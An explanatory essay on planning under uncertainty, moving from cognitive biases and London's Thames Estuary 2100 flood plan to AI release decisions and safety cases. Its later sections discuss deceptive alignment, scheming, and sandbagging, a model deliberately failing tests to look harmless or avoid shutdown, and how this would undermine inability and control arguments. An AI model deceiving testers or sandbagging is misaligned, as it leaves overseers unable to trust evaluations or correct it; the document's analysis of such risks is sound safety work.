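The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of rating a combination of events as likelier than one of those events alone. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an example from professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations, and it gave the higher figure. The invasion provided a reason for the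 break, which made the break easier to imagine.

People also tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can recall or imagine it, which is called the availability heuristic. *Judged frequency of lethal events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) tested how well students and members of an American women's civic organisation could estimate the number of deaths from 41 causes. Participants thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about 15 times as many. Telling people to avoid the bias did not help them correct it.

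Slovic and colleagues warn that discussing a remote hazard can make it seem more likely. Their example is recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms. Leading biologists who developed the technique said publicly that newly created organisms might escape from the laboratory. They soon regretted it, because in the public debate people often forgot that the danger was hypothetical.

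Schoemaker saw a use for this weakness. If people are too sure that the future will resemble the present, an overly convincing story about a different future may bring them closer to a reasonable view. This may well work, but nobody knows how convincing the story should be. A planner who describes theft of a model's weights over three pages and misalignment in one line will probably draw attention to theft, regardless of the evidence for each threat.

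People can also ignore a plausible scenario, especially one about their own failure. Ian Newby-Clark and colleagues (2000) asked people to describe how one of their own tasks might go badly and then predict when they would finish it. The pessimistic scenarios had little effect on the predictions, because people found them implausible and kept relying on the optimistic version. They took pessimistic scenarios more seriously when predicting how long someone else would take. The participants were mostly students with everyday tasks, but developers estimating when their own safeguards will be ready could easily make the same mistake, so it would be sensible to ask an outsider for a second estimate.

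### Backup plans that weaken the first plan

Jihae Shin and Katherine Milkman (2016) found that making a backup plan can reduce the effort people put into their original goal. In one experiment, participants could earn a reward, such as a free snack, by doing well at unscrambling sentences. The researchers first asked some of them to think of other ways to get free food that day in case they did badly, and this group did worse at the task. Further experiments suggested that the backup plan had made them want the reward less.

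A result from a short experiment with a small reward may not carry over to a company's release plan. The effect also depends on effort, so it should not apply to goals that people reach mainly by luck. If it does carry over, it could help or harm safety. Engineers who know that the company has a good plan for responding to misuse might work less hard on preventing it. But managers who have a restricted release ready might be less determined to push through a general one, which could be good. A company can reduce the risk of weaker prevention by giving prevention and response to separate teams, so that the people working on prevention have no fallback of their own.

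### Fantasy documents

Some plans reassure people without being workable. The sociologist Lee Clarke called such plans "fantasy documents" in *Mission Improbable* (1999). His examples include plans for cleaning up huge oil spills, evacuating Long Island after a nuclear accident, and protecting civilians in a nuclear war. Nobody had enough experience of these events to know what would work, so planners compared them to more familiar emergencies. Civil defence officials, for instance, treated nuclear war like a very large natural disaster. The resulting documents helped organisations persuade regulators and the public that they had the danger under control.

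The oil industry's plans for a major tanker spill in Alaska are the clearest case, because a real spill tested them. The plans described how crews would contain and recover the oil. When the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, the main response barge was out of service, and the crews arrived late with too little equipment and failed to recover most of the oil.

Clarke chose extreme cases, so his book does not show how many contingency plans are fantasies. Britain's missing SARS plan may never have existed.

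The obvious way to test a plan is to exercise it at nearly full scale, as Exercise Cygnus did for influenza. Such exercises are expensive, and every scenario with its own plan needs another one. An organisation that can afford only two may be better off with two plans than with ten.

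## The Thames Estuary 2100 plan and its trigger points

The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, wrote a single programme for London's flood defences rather than a separate plan for each possible future. The *Thames Estuary 2100 Plan* (2012) runs to the end of the century and beyond, and it puts off the most expensive decision for decades. The agency worked out how late it could take each step, and it changes the dates as it learns more about the sea.

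### The barrier and the rising sea

London is most at risk of flooding when a high tide coincides with a North Sea storm, which pushes extra water up the estuary. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river in east London, has kept these storm tides out since 1982. Upstream of the barrier, the river walls only need to hold back ordinary high tides, because the Environment Agency closes the gates when it forecasts a tide that would go over the walls. Downstream, where the barrier gives no protection, the walls are higher. The defences protect 1.42 million people, according to the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the plan's first ten years of monitoring.

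The same review found that the sea at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, rose by about 15 cm between 1911 and 2018. From 1990 to 2018 it rose by 3.6 mm a year, more than twice the average for the whole period. Nobody knows how much faster it will rise. Research for the original plan, reported by PreventionWeb, put the likely rise over the next century at 20 to 90 cm. The agency took the top of that range, 90 cm by 2100, as its main assumption. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) explains that the agency also designed the plan to adapt to a rise of up to 2.7 metres. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) gives newer national projections, which include a rise of up to 1.15 metres by 2100.

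The agency uses the extreme figure of 2.7 metres to check that it would not have to start again if the sea rose much faster than expected. It is not building for a rise of that size. Britain's pandemic planners had no similar check on their plan for an emerging disease.

### Seven options for the barrier

By 2070, on current projections, the barrier will no longer give enough protection against storm tides. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* describes seven options:

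- upgrade the existing barrier
- let storm water flow into four areas of marshland, and upgrade the barrier later
- build a new barrier with one set of gates, at either of two sites downstream (two options)
- build a new barrier with two sets of gates, and locks for ships, at either of those sites (two options)
- add a second set of gates and locks to the existing barrier

The four options without a second set of gates have very similar costs and benefits. Storing water on the marshes would need more reliable flood forecasts than the agency has now. The three options with two sets of gates cost too much to justify on current projections. But the agency expects to need a barrier with two sets by 2120, whatever it chooses first. The gates may eventually have to close on every high tide, and a second set would let engineers maintain one while the other was working.

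Keeping all these options open costs money. The Environment Agency needs rights to the land for every option until it chooses one, and land in the area is in great demand. It wants the land for a new barrier secured by 2050, and has marked out search areas of 4 and 7 square kilometres. Most of the options will never be built, so some of this effort will be wasted.

The agency has fixed the heights of the walls, and only the dates for raising them can change. Some downstream walls need another 30 to 60 cm in the first stage and a further 100 to 150 cm in the second. If the sea rises faster, the agency brings the work forward but does not have to redesign it. OpenAI's capability thresholds similarly fix the safeguards but not the date.

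The plan also accepts some flooding. In the marshes of the outer estuary, where there are few buildings, the agency will keep most defences at their present level and let the risk grow. Landowners who want more protection can pay for it themselves. The agency has published a map of the places where it has decided to accept this residual risk.

### What the agency monitors, and what it changed in 2023

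The Environment Agency monitors ten indicators. Five concern the water and the defences: sea level, extreme water levels, river flows, the condition of the walls and the use of the barrier. The other five are the people and property at risk, erosion, wildlife habitat, the social and commercial value of the riverside, and attitudes to flood risk. *Taking an adaptive approach* explains that the agency reviews the indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten. After a review, the agency can leave the plan alone, change its dates or switch to a different option.

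The first full update came out in April 2023, a year later than the agency had promised. The main changes to the dates were these:

| Step | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise walls downstream, first stage | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise walls upstream, first stage | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose an option for the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have that option working | 2070 | 2070 |
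| Raise walls upstream, second stage | 2100 | 2090 |

The schedule for raising the upstream walls changed because the agency was having to close the barrier more often, a problem that monitoring sea level alone would not have revealed. Climate London's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) notes that the sea was rising about as fast as the plan had assumed, which gave no reason to replace the barrier before 2070. But each closure interrupts shipping and leaves less time for maintenance, so the agency set a limit of 50 closures a year on average. Higher walls upstream would let it leave the gates open on more high tides.

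The date for choosing an option moved because the Environment Agency decided that it needed 30 years for planning, approval and construction, instead of 20. According to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, it also increased the planning time for the downstream walls from 5 years to between 10 and 15. In 2012 it had favoured two options, upgrading the existing barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. By 2023 the costs and benefits of the options had become more similar, so the agency kept every option and promised to reassess them by 2030.

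Even these dates may be too late. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) lists a summary of its 15-year monitoring review, published in August 2026. Rosanes's *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* reports that senior officials told the Financial Times that month that the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because frequent use was wearing it out. The newspaper also said that closures would reach 50 a year by 2035, according to Greenwich Wire (2026). That is 15 years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls. The agency already plans to stop closing the gates for small river floods, which can reduce the number of closures.

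If a new barrier takes 30 years, the agency has to choose by 2030 for London to have it by 2060, and should have chosen in 2020 if London needs it by 2050. e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood* reports a similar objection from the hydrologist Hannah Cloke, who criticises the agency's "wait-and-see attitude" and notes that the existing barrier took 31 years to build after the 1953 flood. The agency replies that it has planned for the higher official scenario and will reassess its options before the 2030 review.

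The cost is also uncertain. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* estimates £16.2 billion for the whole programme from 2023 to 2100, about 50% more than the 2012 estimate. According to the IET, a British engineering institution, the Financial Times put a replacement barrier alone at £20 billion or more. The figures may use different prices, but the gap is large enough to suggest that one is badly wrong.

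### How to set a trigger

The Thames plan is one example of a general method that has several versions. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed one of them, assumption-based planning, for the US Army. In *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), Dewar tells planners to start by listing the assumptions that a plan depends on. An assumption is "load-bearing" if its failure would force a major change to the plan, and vulnerable if something could plausibly make it fail while the plan is in use. For each assumption that is both, planners look for signs that it is starting to fail, called signposts. They then choose actions to make failure less likely and to prepare for it.

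A developer planning a general release might assume that the model's refusals will stop people from misusing it. The time skilled testers need to get past those refusals would be a signpost. The developer could make failure less likely by paying outsiders to report weaknesses, and prepare for it by having a restricted version ready. Britain's preparations for emerging diseases depended on a similar assumption, that contact tracing would succeed.

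The next task is to decide when to act. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, a paper on the Thames work, explains how to do it. Planners choose a threshold, which is the value of an indicator at which the new works must be ready. They estimate when the indicator will reach it, and count back by the time that planning and construction will take. Since the estimate may be wrong, they move the decision earlier still. If planners check the indicator only now and then, they also have to allow for the gap between checks. For an indicator that rises, the calculation is roughly:

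trigger = threshold − fastest plausible rate × (lead time + time between checks)

The agency has allowed 30 years for the new barrier and reviews the plan every five years. At the recent rate of 3.6 mm a year, the sea would rise by about 13 cm over the combined 35 years. The agency should choose an option while the sea is still at least 13 cm below the level at which the old barrier stops being good enough. If the rate might double, the margin should be 25 cm.

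The same calculation works for a falling indicator. Suppose, in an invented example, that testers now need 60 hours to break a model's safeguards, and the developer considers anything below 20 hours unsafe. The time could fall by 5 hours a week, new filters take four weeks to build, and the testers report every two weeks. The developer should start building the filters when the time falls to 20 + 5 × (4 + 2) = 50 hours. With a trigger at 20 hours, the work would start only when the protection was already too weak. Early triggers cause more false alarms, and a team that has rebuilt its filters several times for nothing may start ignoring the triggers.

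Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues, in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), combine many such decisions into a map. Each action ends where it no longer meets its target, and the map shows which other actions are still available from there. Planners can then easily see when a cheap first step would rule out a better one later. Publishing a model's weights is an extreme example of such a step.

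Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), describe robust decision making, a method for finding the conditions in which a plan fails. Analysts use computers to simulate the plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, look for what the failures have in common, change the plan and try again. They don't have to agree on how likely each future is, but they need a model of how actions lead to results. Engineers have good models of water flowing over a wall, but nobody has a comparable model of how people will misuse an AI system.

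### A release decision with invented costs

Robust decision making often compares plans by their regret, which is the difference between what a plan costs in a given scenario and what the cheapest plan would have cost in that scenario. In 1951, the statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the plan whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest.

Suppose a developer must choose between general release, restricted access and internal use, and considers three scenarios for the following year. In A, the safeguards hold. In B, someone breaks the safeguards against misuse. In C, the model exceeds its instructions and does damage on its own. The costs in the table are invented and combine harm to the public with the benefits lost by holding the model back. The figures in brackets are regrets.

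| Option | A | B | C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 0 (0) | 100 (95) | 80 (30) | 95 |
| Restricted access | 20 (20) | 30 (25) | 50 (0) | 25 |
| Internal use | 40 (40) | 5 (0) | 60 (10) | 40 |

In scenario B, general release has a loss of 100 and internal use has a loss of 5, so the regret of general release is 95. Restricted access has a maximum regret of 25, the lowest of any option.

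Now suppose the developer is 90% sure that the safeguards will hold and gives B and C a 5% chance each. An option's expected cost is the sum of its costs in each scenario, each multiplied by the probability of that scenario. For general release, this is 0.90 × 0 + 0.05 × 100 + 0.05 × 80 = 9. It is 22 for restricted access and 39.25 for internal use. General release is now easily the best choice, although the costs in each scenario haven't changed.

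Then a colleague suggests scenario D, in which any outside access leads to harm, perhaps because customers can learn enough from the model's answers to copy a dangerous ability. Here general release and restricted access each have a loss of 90, and internal use has a loss of zero. The largest regrets become 95, 90 and 40, so the rule now selects internal use.

It would do so even if D had a one in a million chance, because the rule ignores probability. Anyone who wants a particular answer can get it by adding a scenario or leaving one out. Expected cost is much less sensitive to the list of scenarios. If D's probability came entirely out of A's, it would have to reach about 23% before internal use had a lower expected cost than general release. But someone who wants a particular answer from expected cost can adjust the probabilities.

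The table also treats B and C as alternatives, although both could easily happen to the same model in the same year. If the combined loss is the sum of the two, adding a column for both leaves the largest regret of restricted access at 25, so the omission does not matter here, though it could with other numbers.

These calculations assume that the developer chooses once and never changes course. Suppose instead that it can start cautiously and learns after three months whether the safeguards are holding. If they are, it switches to general release, and the loss from its caution falls by three quarters. Suppose too that any harm in B or C happens immediately, so learning about it later does not help. Starting with restricted access then has an expected loss of 8.5, slightly below the 9 for immediate general release. Starting with internal use has an expected loss of 12.25, but its largest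 regret is only 10. General release is no longer the best choice under either rule. The advantage of starting cautiously depends on reliable evidence at three months, because a developer that wrongly concludes its safeguards are holding will widen access and lose the benefit of waiting.

### Which rule suits which decision

Expected cost suits decisions that a developer makes often, with good data and losses it can recover from, such as how strictly to filter ordinary spam. The developer can measure how much spam gets through and correct a mistake the next month.

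Expected cost is a poor guide when nobody can defend the probabilities, but it can still help to work out how much the decision depends on them. In the example without D, if B and C are equally likely, general release has the lowest expected cost until each reaches about 14%. If everyone at the developer agrees that the chance is far below that, they do not need an exact figure. If some think it is 5% and others 30%, expected cost will not settle the argument, and regret may be more useful.

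Regret is a strange measure for severe harm, though. Restricted access has a regret of zero in scenario C only because the other options do even worse, and its loss is still 50. If 50 stood for thousands of deaths, a regret of zero would be little comfort. Both rules also add up losses that fall on different people. The developer loses revenue when it holds a model back, but the public suffers most of the harm if the developer releases one too early.

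For severe and irreversible harms, it seems better to start with a limit on risk. The developer first rules out every option that leaves too much risk on any pathway, as a safety case requires, and then chooses among the rest by expected cost or regret. A pathway nobody has listed still has no limit, but this approach prevents a large commercial benefit from outweighing a small chance of catastrophe.

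### RAND's advice on AI

RAND has since applied similar ideas to AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews forecasts of when AI systems will be able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Experts looking at the same data disagree by decades, so the researchers advise governments to stop debating exact probabilities and prepare for a range of futures. They recommend contingency plans for the early arrival of such systems, with concrete triggers for reassessing those plans.

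They give two examples of triggers: an AI system completing software projects that last several weeks without help, and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. If either happened, planners would need to revise the assumptions behind their slower scenarios. The second trigger needs a more precise definition, because companies could measure half of AI research by tasks, by hours or by the importance of the results, and might reach the threshold years apart as a result.

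Sarma and colleagues also want governments to respond to different kinds of evidence in different areas. Security measures should respond to what a model can do in tests before release, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern even before anyone can buy it. Help for workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs, but governments need to have the systems for delivering it ready by then. The researchers take seriously the objection that too much caution also does harm, for example by preventing useful research. They therefore favour investments that are useful in most futures, such as the ability to test models, which is close to Patrick Vallance's advice on pandemics.

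Elsewhere in their report, they warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI systems have already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one led to a dramatic change in policy. People disagree about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. This is a reasonable worry about large decisions, but it doesn't justify a developer having no automatic responses at all.

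The Thames has both kinds of trigger. The agency closes the barrier without consultation when it forecasts a tide above the upstream walls, because closing it is cheap and easy to reverse, and delay could be disastrous. If monitoring suggests that the barrier is wearing out, the agency starts a review that may last years, because the resulting decision commits billions of pounds. A developer could similarly suspend access automatically when testers find a serious weakness, and leave the decision about the model's future to a review.

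RAND's report reviews forecasting methods and does not test triggers, so its advice depends on general reasoning. Language models drafted most of the text under the direction of researchers, who checked and revised it.

### Where the comparison with floods breaks down

A trigger point helps only if the response can be completed before the danger arrives. The Environment Agency can review its plan every five years and take 30 years to build a barrier because the sea rises by millimetres a year. Sarma and colleagues think that even yearly assessments could be too slow for AI. Some leaders of AI companies expect human-level systems within one to four years, and the researchers accept that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready by then.

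The sea also does not react to the defences, whereas people who want to misuse a model will study its safeguards and look for a way round them. A capable model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Competitors react too, and Sarma and colleagues point out that a forecast of rapid progress can attract investment that speeds progress up.

Indicators of AI progress are less reliable than tide gauges, which have given useful readings for over a century. Developers train their models to do well on popular tests, and the questions leak into the training data. On one widely used test of expert knowledge, scores rose from about 43% in 2020 to 86.4% in 2023, and leading models soon scored so similarly that the test could barely distinguish them. If a developer relies on one test for its trigger, that test may no longer measure anything useful by the time it matters.

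Some dangers come without warning. In the invented example, the time testers needed to break the safeguards fell by at most 5 hours a week, but in practice someone might discover a phrase that breaks them in a minute and post it online the same evening. No trigger can be early enough for that, so the developer has to limit access or add a second, independent safeguard before release.

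## A safety case for two hazards at once

A second safeguard is only useful if it does not fail together with the first, and whoever writes a safety case has to show that it won't. Showing this is harder when the case covers several hazards. Feakins and colleagues drew up a worked example with two hazards. In the first, a model gives people material useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In the second, deceptive alignment, a model behaves well in training and tests because this serves aims its developer did not intend.

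The example does not describe a real model. Its main weakness is that it treats the two hazards separately, even though one of them casts doubt on the evidence about the other.

### From the top claim to the evidence

Feakins and colleagues use Goal Structuring Notation, a type of flow chart in which each claim rests on the claims below it. The notation is common in safety engineering, and they cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this form.

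The top claim is that the AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in its operational context. Notes beside the claim define its terms. Catastrophic impact includes widespread loss of control and large-scale, irreversible physical damage from malicious use. The operational context might be a public release through an API or use within a transport system.

The next step is to argue about each hazardous event on a list, which consists of CBRN output, deceptive alignment and "etc". A marker on the chart shows that the argument requires confidence that the list is complete and relevant, but the example doesn't give reasons for that confidence. Omitting them is acceptable in an illustration, but a developer would have to give them, because the top claim doesn't follow without them.

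Below the list, the chart splits into two branches. Each claims that the developer has sufficiently controlled one hazard, and each divides the controls into three stages:

| Stage | CBRN output | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Filter weapons material out of the training data, and train the model to withhold what it learns anyway | Train the model so that its written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers, and examine its internal workings for signs that it recognises tests |
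| Deployment | Give the model written rules, and verify users before granting wider access | Have another model watch for deception |
| After deployment | Monitor the model's answers for weapons material | Monitor for written reasoning that is misleading |

The evidence at the bottom of the chart has placeholders instead of results. For example, filtering the data cut harmful answers by "X%" compared with earlier models, and testers needed more than "X hours" to get past the written rules. A developer can see from this what kind of evidence to collect, but not how much is enough. A 90% cut in harmful answers might still leave enough to help someone build a weapon. Carmakers can look up the level of safety they need in an international standard, and Feakins and colleagues would like AI developers to have something similar.

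In the first row of the table, Feakins and colleagues apply their own advice to start a safety case before the model exists. They also want managers to consider a new design's risks before anyone builds it. Some designs may perform better but reason in a form people cannot read. Choosing one would undermine the last control in the deception branch, which is to monitor the model's reasoning.

They also argue that a safe organisation matters more as models become more capable. AISI similarly says that a full safety case would cover the developer's safety culture and staff training. Neither branch of the worked example contains a claim about this.

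### The risk assessment behind the chart

A developer has to assess the risks before drawing the chart. Feakins and colleagues follow the usual order in safety engineering, in which the developer describes the system and its setting, identifies the hazards, and estimates how likely and how severe each one is. The developer then removes the hazards it can, reduces the risk from the others, and records the risk that remains.

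The model can produce CBRN output because its training data contains weapons-related information, and there is too much data to remove all of that information. The developer therefore uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model on people's ratings of its answers. This is imperfect, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which teaches the model a set of safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. Some risk remains after both kinds of training, and someone has to accept it.

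Researchers have also studied whether deliberative alignment reduces deception. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own, from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that a developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. This seems premature, because the figures come from tests, and a model that recognised the tests could do well on them and still scheme elsewhere.

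The worst outcomes raise a different problem. A risk assessment combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and Feakins and colleagues point out that the severity of an existential catastrophe appears to be infinite. They turn to the British principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a developer stop reducing a risk when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Applying this principle to an existential catastrophe requires someone to set a finite limit on the risk first, because if the harm is infinite, no cost is disproportionate to even a tiny reduction in its probability, and the developer could never stop.

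### The templates of 2024

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) covered only one hazard, cyber attack, but in much more detail. They argued that a model was not capable enough to add unacceptable risk, even without safeguards.

The argument starts from risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, an AI system helps a person with some technical knowledge but no expertise find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer then chooses tasks that stand in for the real attack, such as "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player has to break into a test system and find a hidden piece of text. The developer measures how well people of different skill levels do, and then tests the model. The argument fails if the model can raise a non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

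A low score proves little if the testers did not try hard enough. The template therefore requires them to give the model tools, improve its instructions and train it further on the task, until more effort makes little difference. It also allows developers to concentrate on the easiest attacks, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This saves a lot of work, but AI models' abilities are uneven, so a model that fails at something people find easy may still succeed at something they find hard.

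The template does have a place for other hazards. It lists CBRN weapons and loss of control beside cyber attack, and includes a claim that this list covers every major area of risk and that the total risk is acceptable. Goemans and colleagues treat this claim as outside the scope of their paper and expect developers to support it with third-party assessments. In a footnote to an example, they simply presume that risks that are acceptable individually are acceptable together.

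Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, proposed a more general method with six steps:

1. Describe everything the developer wants to deploy, including the models, the other software and the staff.
2. List the unacceptable outcomes.
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, such as that nobody will steal the weights.
4. Divide the whole into smaller systems, such as an AI agent and the filter that checks its output.
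5. Show that no single system is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself.
6. Show that the systems are unlikely to cause one by interacting.

The two-hazard example has no equivalent of the sixth step.

They also described four types of argument: the model cannot cause a catastrophe (inability), it cannot do so given the restrictions on it (control), it could but will not (trustworthiness), or credible AI advisers judge it safe (deference). They expected developers to move through these in order as models improved. In 2024 developers relied mostly on inability, as Buhl and colleagues did in their sketch of a model with a trillion parameters. Buhl and colleagues add that a developer must show that it followed its own safety framework and explain why doing so keeps the risk acceptable.

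Much of this work is provisional. Feakins and colleagues list 13 papers and company policies on AI safety cases and find that none had been formally peer reviewed.

### Adding up the pathways

Suppose a developer has found five pathways to a catastrophe and shown that each has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to one. The chance that at least one of them does is at most the sum, 5 in 1,000, however the pathways are related. If each has a chance of exactly 1 in 1,000, the total is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 4.99 in 1,000, when they are independent, and 1 in 1,000 when they only lead to catastrophe together. A developer who doesn't know how they are related should use the sum.

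A limit of 1 in 1,000 for the whole model leaves an average of 1 in 5,000 for each of the five pathways. The shares need not be equal. If one pathway is especially expensive to block, the developer could allow it 6 in 10,000 and hold the other four to 1 in 10,000 each.

Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe during a "deployment window", a fixed period after which the developer needs a new assessment. Risk also adds up across windows. If each window lasts three months and a developer wrongly allows each of the five pathways the full 0.1% every time, the total risk over a year could reach 5 × 4 × 0.1% = 2%.

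The argument itself may also be wrong. Suppose a safety case depends on seven steps, and the developer is 95% sure of each. If errors are independent, the chance that all seven are right is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. Suppose also that the risk is 1 in 1,000 if the argument is right and 1 in 100 if it is wrong. The overall risk is then 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.0037, nearly four times the 1 in 1,000 that the developer would report. Most of that risk comes from the possibility of a mistake in the argument, so checking the weakest step may do more good than adding another safeguard.

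Goemans and colleagues avoid numerical limits because they think that nobody can reliably connect test results to such limits, and that numbers would suggest more rigour than there is. They are probably right. But a reviewer who accepts five "low" risks has also accepted their total, and without numbers it is harder to see that the total may not be low.

The sum also covers only the pathways on the list. If the unlisted pathways have a combined 2 in 1,000 chance, work on the listed ones can't bring the total risk under 1 in 1,000.

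### Safeguards that fail together

Combining safeguards that fail independently makes it much less likely that all of them fail at once. If three such safeguards each fail 10% of the time, all three fail together 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

If there is also a 5% chance of a single event that defeats all three safeguards, the chance of total failure becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095, or about 5.1%, which is roughly fifty times higher. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would only lower this to 5.0%. Halving the chance of the shared failure would lower it to about 2.6%.

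In AI, one such shared cause is sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities by deliberately doing badly in a test, for example to avoid being shut down. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues called sandbagging hypothetical and thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) describes a hypothetical developer that can no longer rule it out.

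Sandbagging would weaken every inability argument at once. Even if different experts wrote separate tests for biology, chemistry and cyber attack, a model could deliberately fail them all to look harmless. Sandbagging would also weaken the other types of argument. Control arguments depend on tests showing that the model cannot evade its restrictions, and a model could deliberately fail those too. Arguments that a model is trustworthy would not hold if it deceived its testers. AI advisers would be no help if their training had given them the same fault.

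In the worked example by Feakins and colleagues, deceptive alignment is therefore both a hazard in one branch and a reason to doubt the test results in the other. The chart does not connect these two roles. A developer could fix this by adding a claim to the CBRN branch that the model was not hiding what it knew. The deception branch already includes relevant evidence on how often the model showed signs of recognising a test. Some of the CBRN controls also depend less on the model's honesty. For example, verifying users works the same way whether or not the model is deceptive.

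Testers can partly counter sandbagging by training the model on examples of successful work and checking whether its scores jump, because the training would make it hard for the model to keep failing. But Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that this can miss abilities if the examples are poor or if the model does not apply what it has learned to new tasks. Foreign governments may also have better examples than the developer, such as private collections of software weaknesses.

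### Pathways that combine and safeguards that conflict

Theft of a model followed by misuse is more dangerous than assessing each hazard separately would suggest. Stealing the weights harms nobody directly, and misuse through an ordinary account may be unlikely to succeed. But once a thief has a copy, the filtered training data is the only CBRN control in the worked example that would still offer much protection, and the thief could try to add the missing material back.

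Suppose the chance of theft is 2%, and the chance that an ordinary user causes a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000. The combined risk is the chance of theft multiplied by the chance of catastrophe once a thief has an unprotected copy. If that second chance is 10%, the combined risk is 0.02 × 0.1 = 2 in 1,000, already twice the limit for the whole model. Using the ordinary-user figure instead would give 2 in a million, which is a thousand times too low.

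People and models can also do harm together. Clymer and colleagues mention AI systems that, on their own initiative, work with malicious people to develop weapons of mass destruction. If separate teams assess misuse and misalignment, each could assume that the other has assessed this risk. Similarly, a misaligned model working on a developer's own network might weaken the security that protects the weights.

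Some safeguards reduce one risk and increase another. Feakins and colleagues give the example of training on human ratings, which makes a model less likely to give out weapons information but can also make it more sycophantic, or prone to telling users what they want to hear. They note that sycophancy could reinforce biases or harm users psychologically, and that the risk owner may decide to accept this risk.

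Other conflicts seem likely. To test thoroughly for weapons knowledge, a developer may have to train a version of the model that is better at the dangerous task, and this version would be more valuable to a thief. Restricting access reduces misuse but leaves fewer outsiders to notice that the model is misbehaving. A developer that assesses each safeguard only against the hazard it was designed for will miss these effects. One simple precaution is to fill in every cell of a table with a row for each safeguard and a column for each hazard.

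### How developers search for hazards

Safety engineers have several methods for finding hazards. In a fault tree they start from the accident, while in failure modes and effects analysis they take each component in turn and work out how it could fail and what would happen next. Clymer and colleagues based their six steps on methods of this kind.

A hazard and operability study is a structured "what if" review in which a team applies prompts such as "none", "more", "late" and "reverse" to each part of a process. For an AI model's monitoring system, the team might use "none" to ask what happens if the monitor stops working unnoticed. They might take "more" to mean more alerts than staff can read, and "late" to mean an alert that arrives after the attack is over.

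System-theoretic process analysis looks at how people and machines control one another. Analysts start with the events they want to avoid, draw a diagram of who controls what, and ask how each control could fail to have the desired effect. A control may be missing, wrong, badly timed or too brief. For example, an employee might correctly suspend a user's account but restore it before anyone has checked the user's other accounts. No component has failed, so an analysis of component failures might overlook this problem.

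Koessler and Schuett think that fault trees alone are too simple to give deep insight into AI catastrophes, which may have interacting technical, economic and political causes. They encourage AI companies to use system-theoretic analysis and, even more strongly, lists that classify known risks. They also warn against relying on a single method, and do not think the methods they review would be sufficient even together.

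The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes a simpler approach for cyber risk. Analysts typically start with the most severe outcomes, such as a destructive attack on infrastructure, and identify them partly from past disasters such as NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017. This makes the scenarios realistic, but past attacks are a poor guide to those that only became possible with AI.

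None of these methods can prove that a list is complete. Each starts from a description of the system, and anything missing from the description is likely to be missing from the results. The problem is worse for AI models because people can use them for almost anything. Governments also keep some attack methods secret. Goemans and colleagues say that handling this kind of uncertainty is perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases.

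An author can make a list logically complete by adding "everything else". Goemans and colleagues did something similar when they divided cyber attacks into conventional and novel ones. Every attack must be one or the other, but the division doesn't identify what the novel attacks would be. To support the claim that novel attacks pose no unacceptable risk, they offer monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. Feakins and colleagues object that an argument is missing here. Good monitoring is evidence that the developer would notice a new kind of attack, not that the risk from it would be acceptable. Goemans and colleagues themselves point out that the harm might come too quickly for a response, and that a company has strong reasons not to switch off its product.

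The "everything else" category is also easy to underestimate, as people did in the fault-tree experiment, but a developer can roughly estimate its size by having two teams search for hazards separately. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards and the other finds 15, with 12 in common, so together they have found 23. The second team found 60% of the first team's hazards. If it also found 60% of all hazards, there are about 25 in total, and both teams missed about two. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way. The estimate will be too low if both teams have read the same papers and tend to miss the same hazards, which is likely in a small field.

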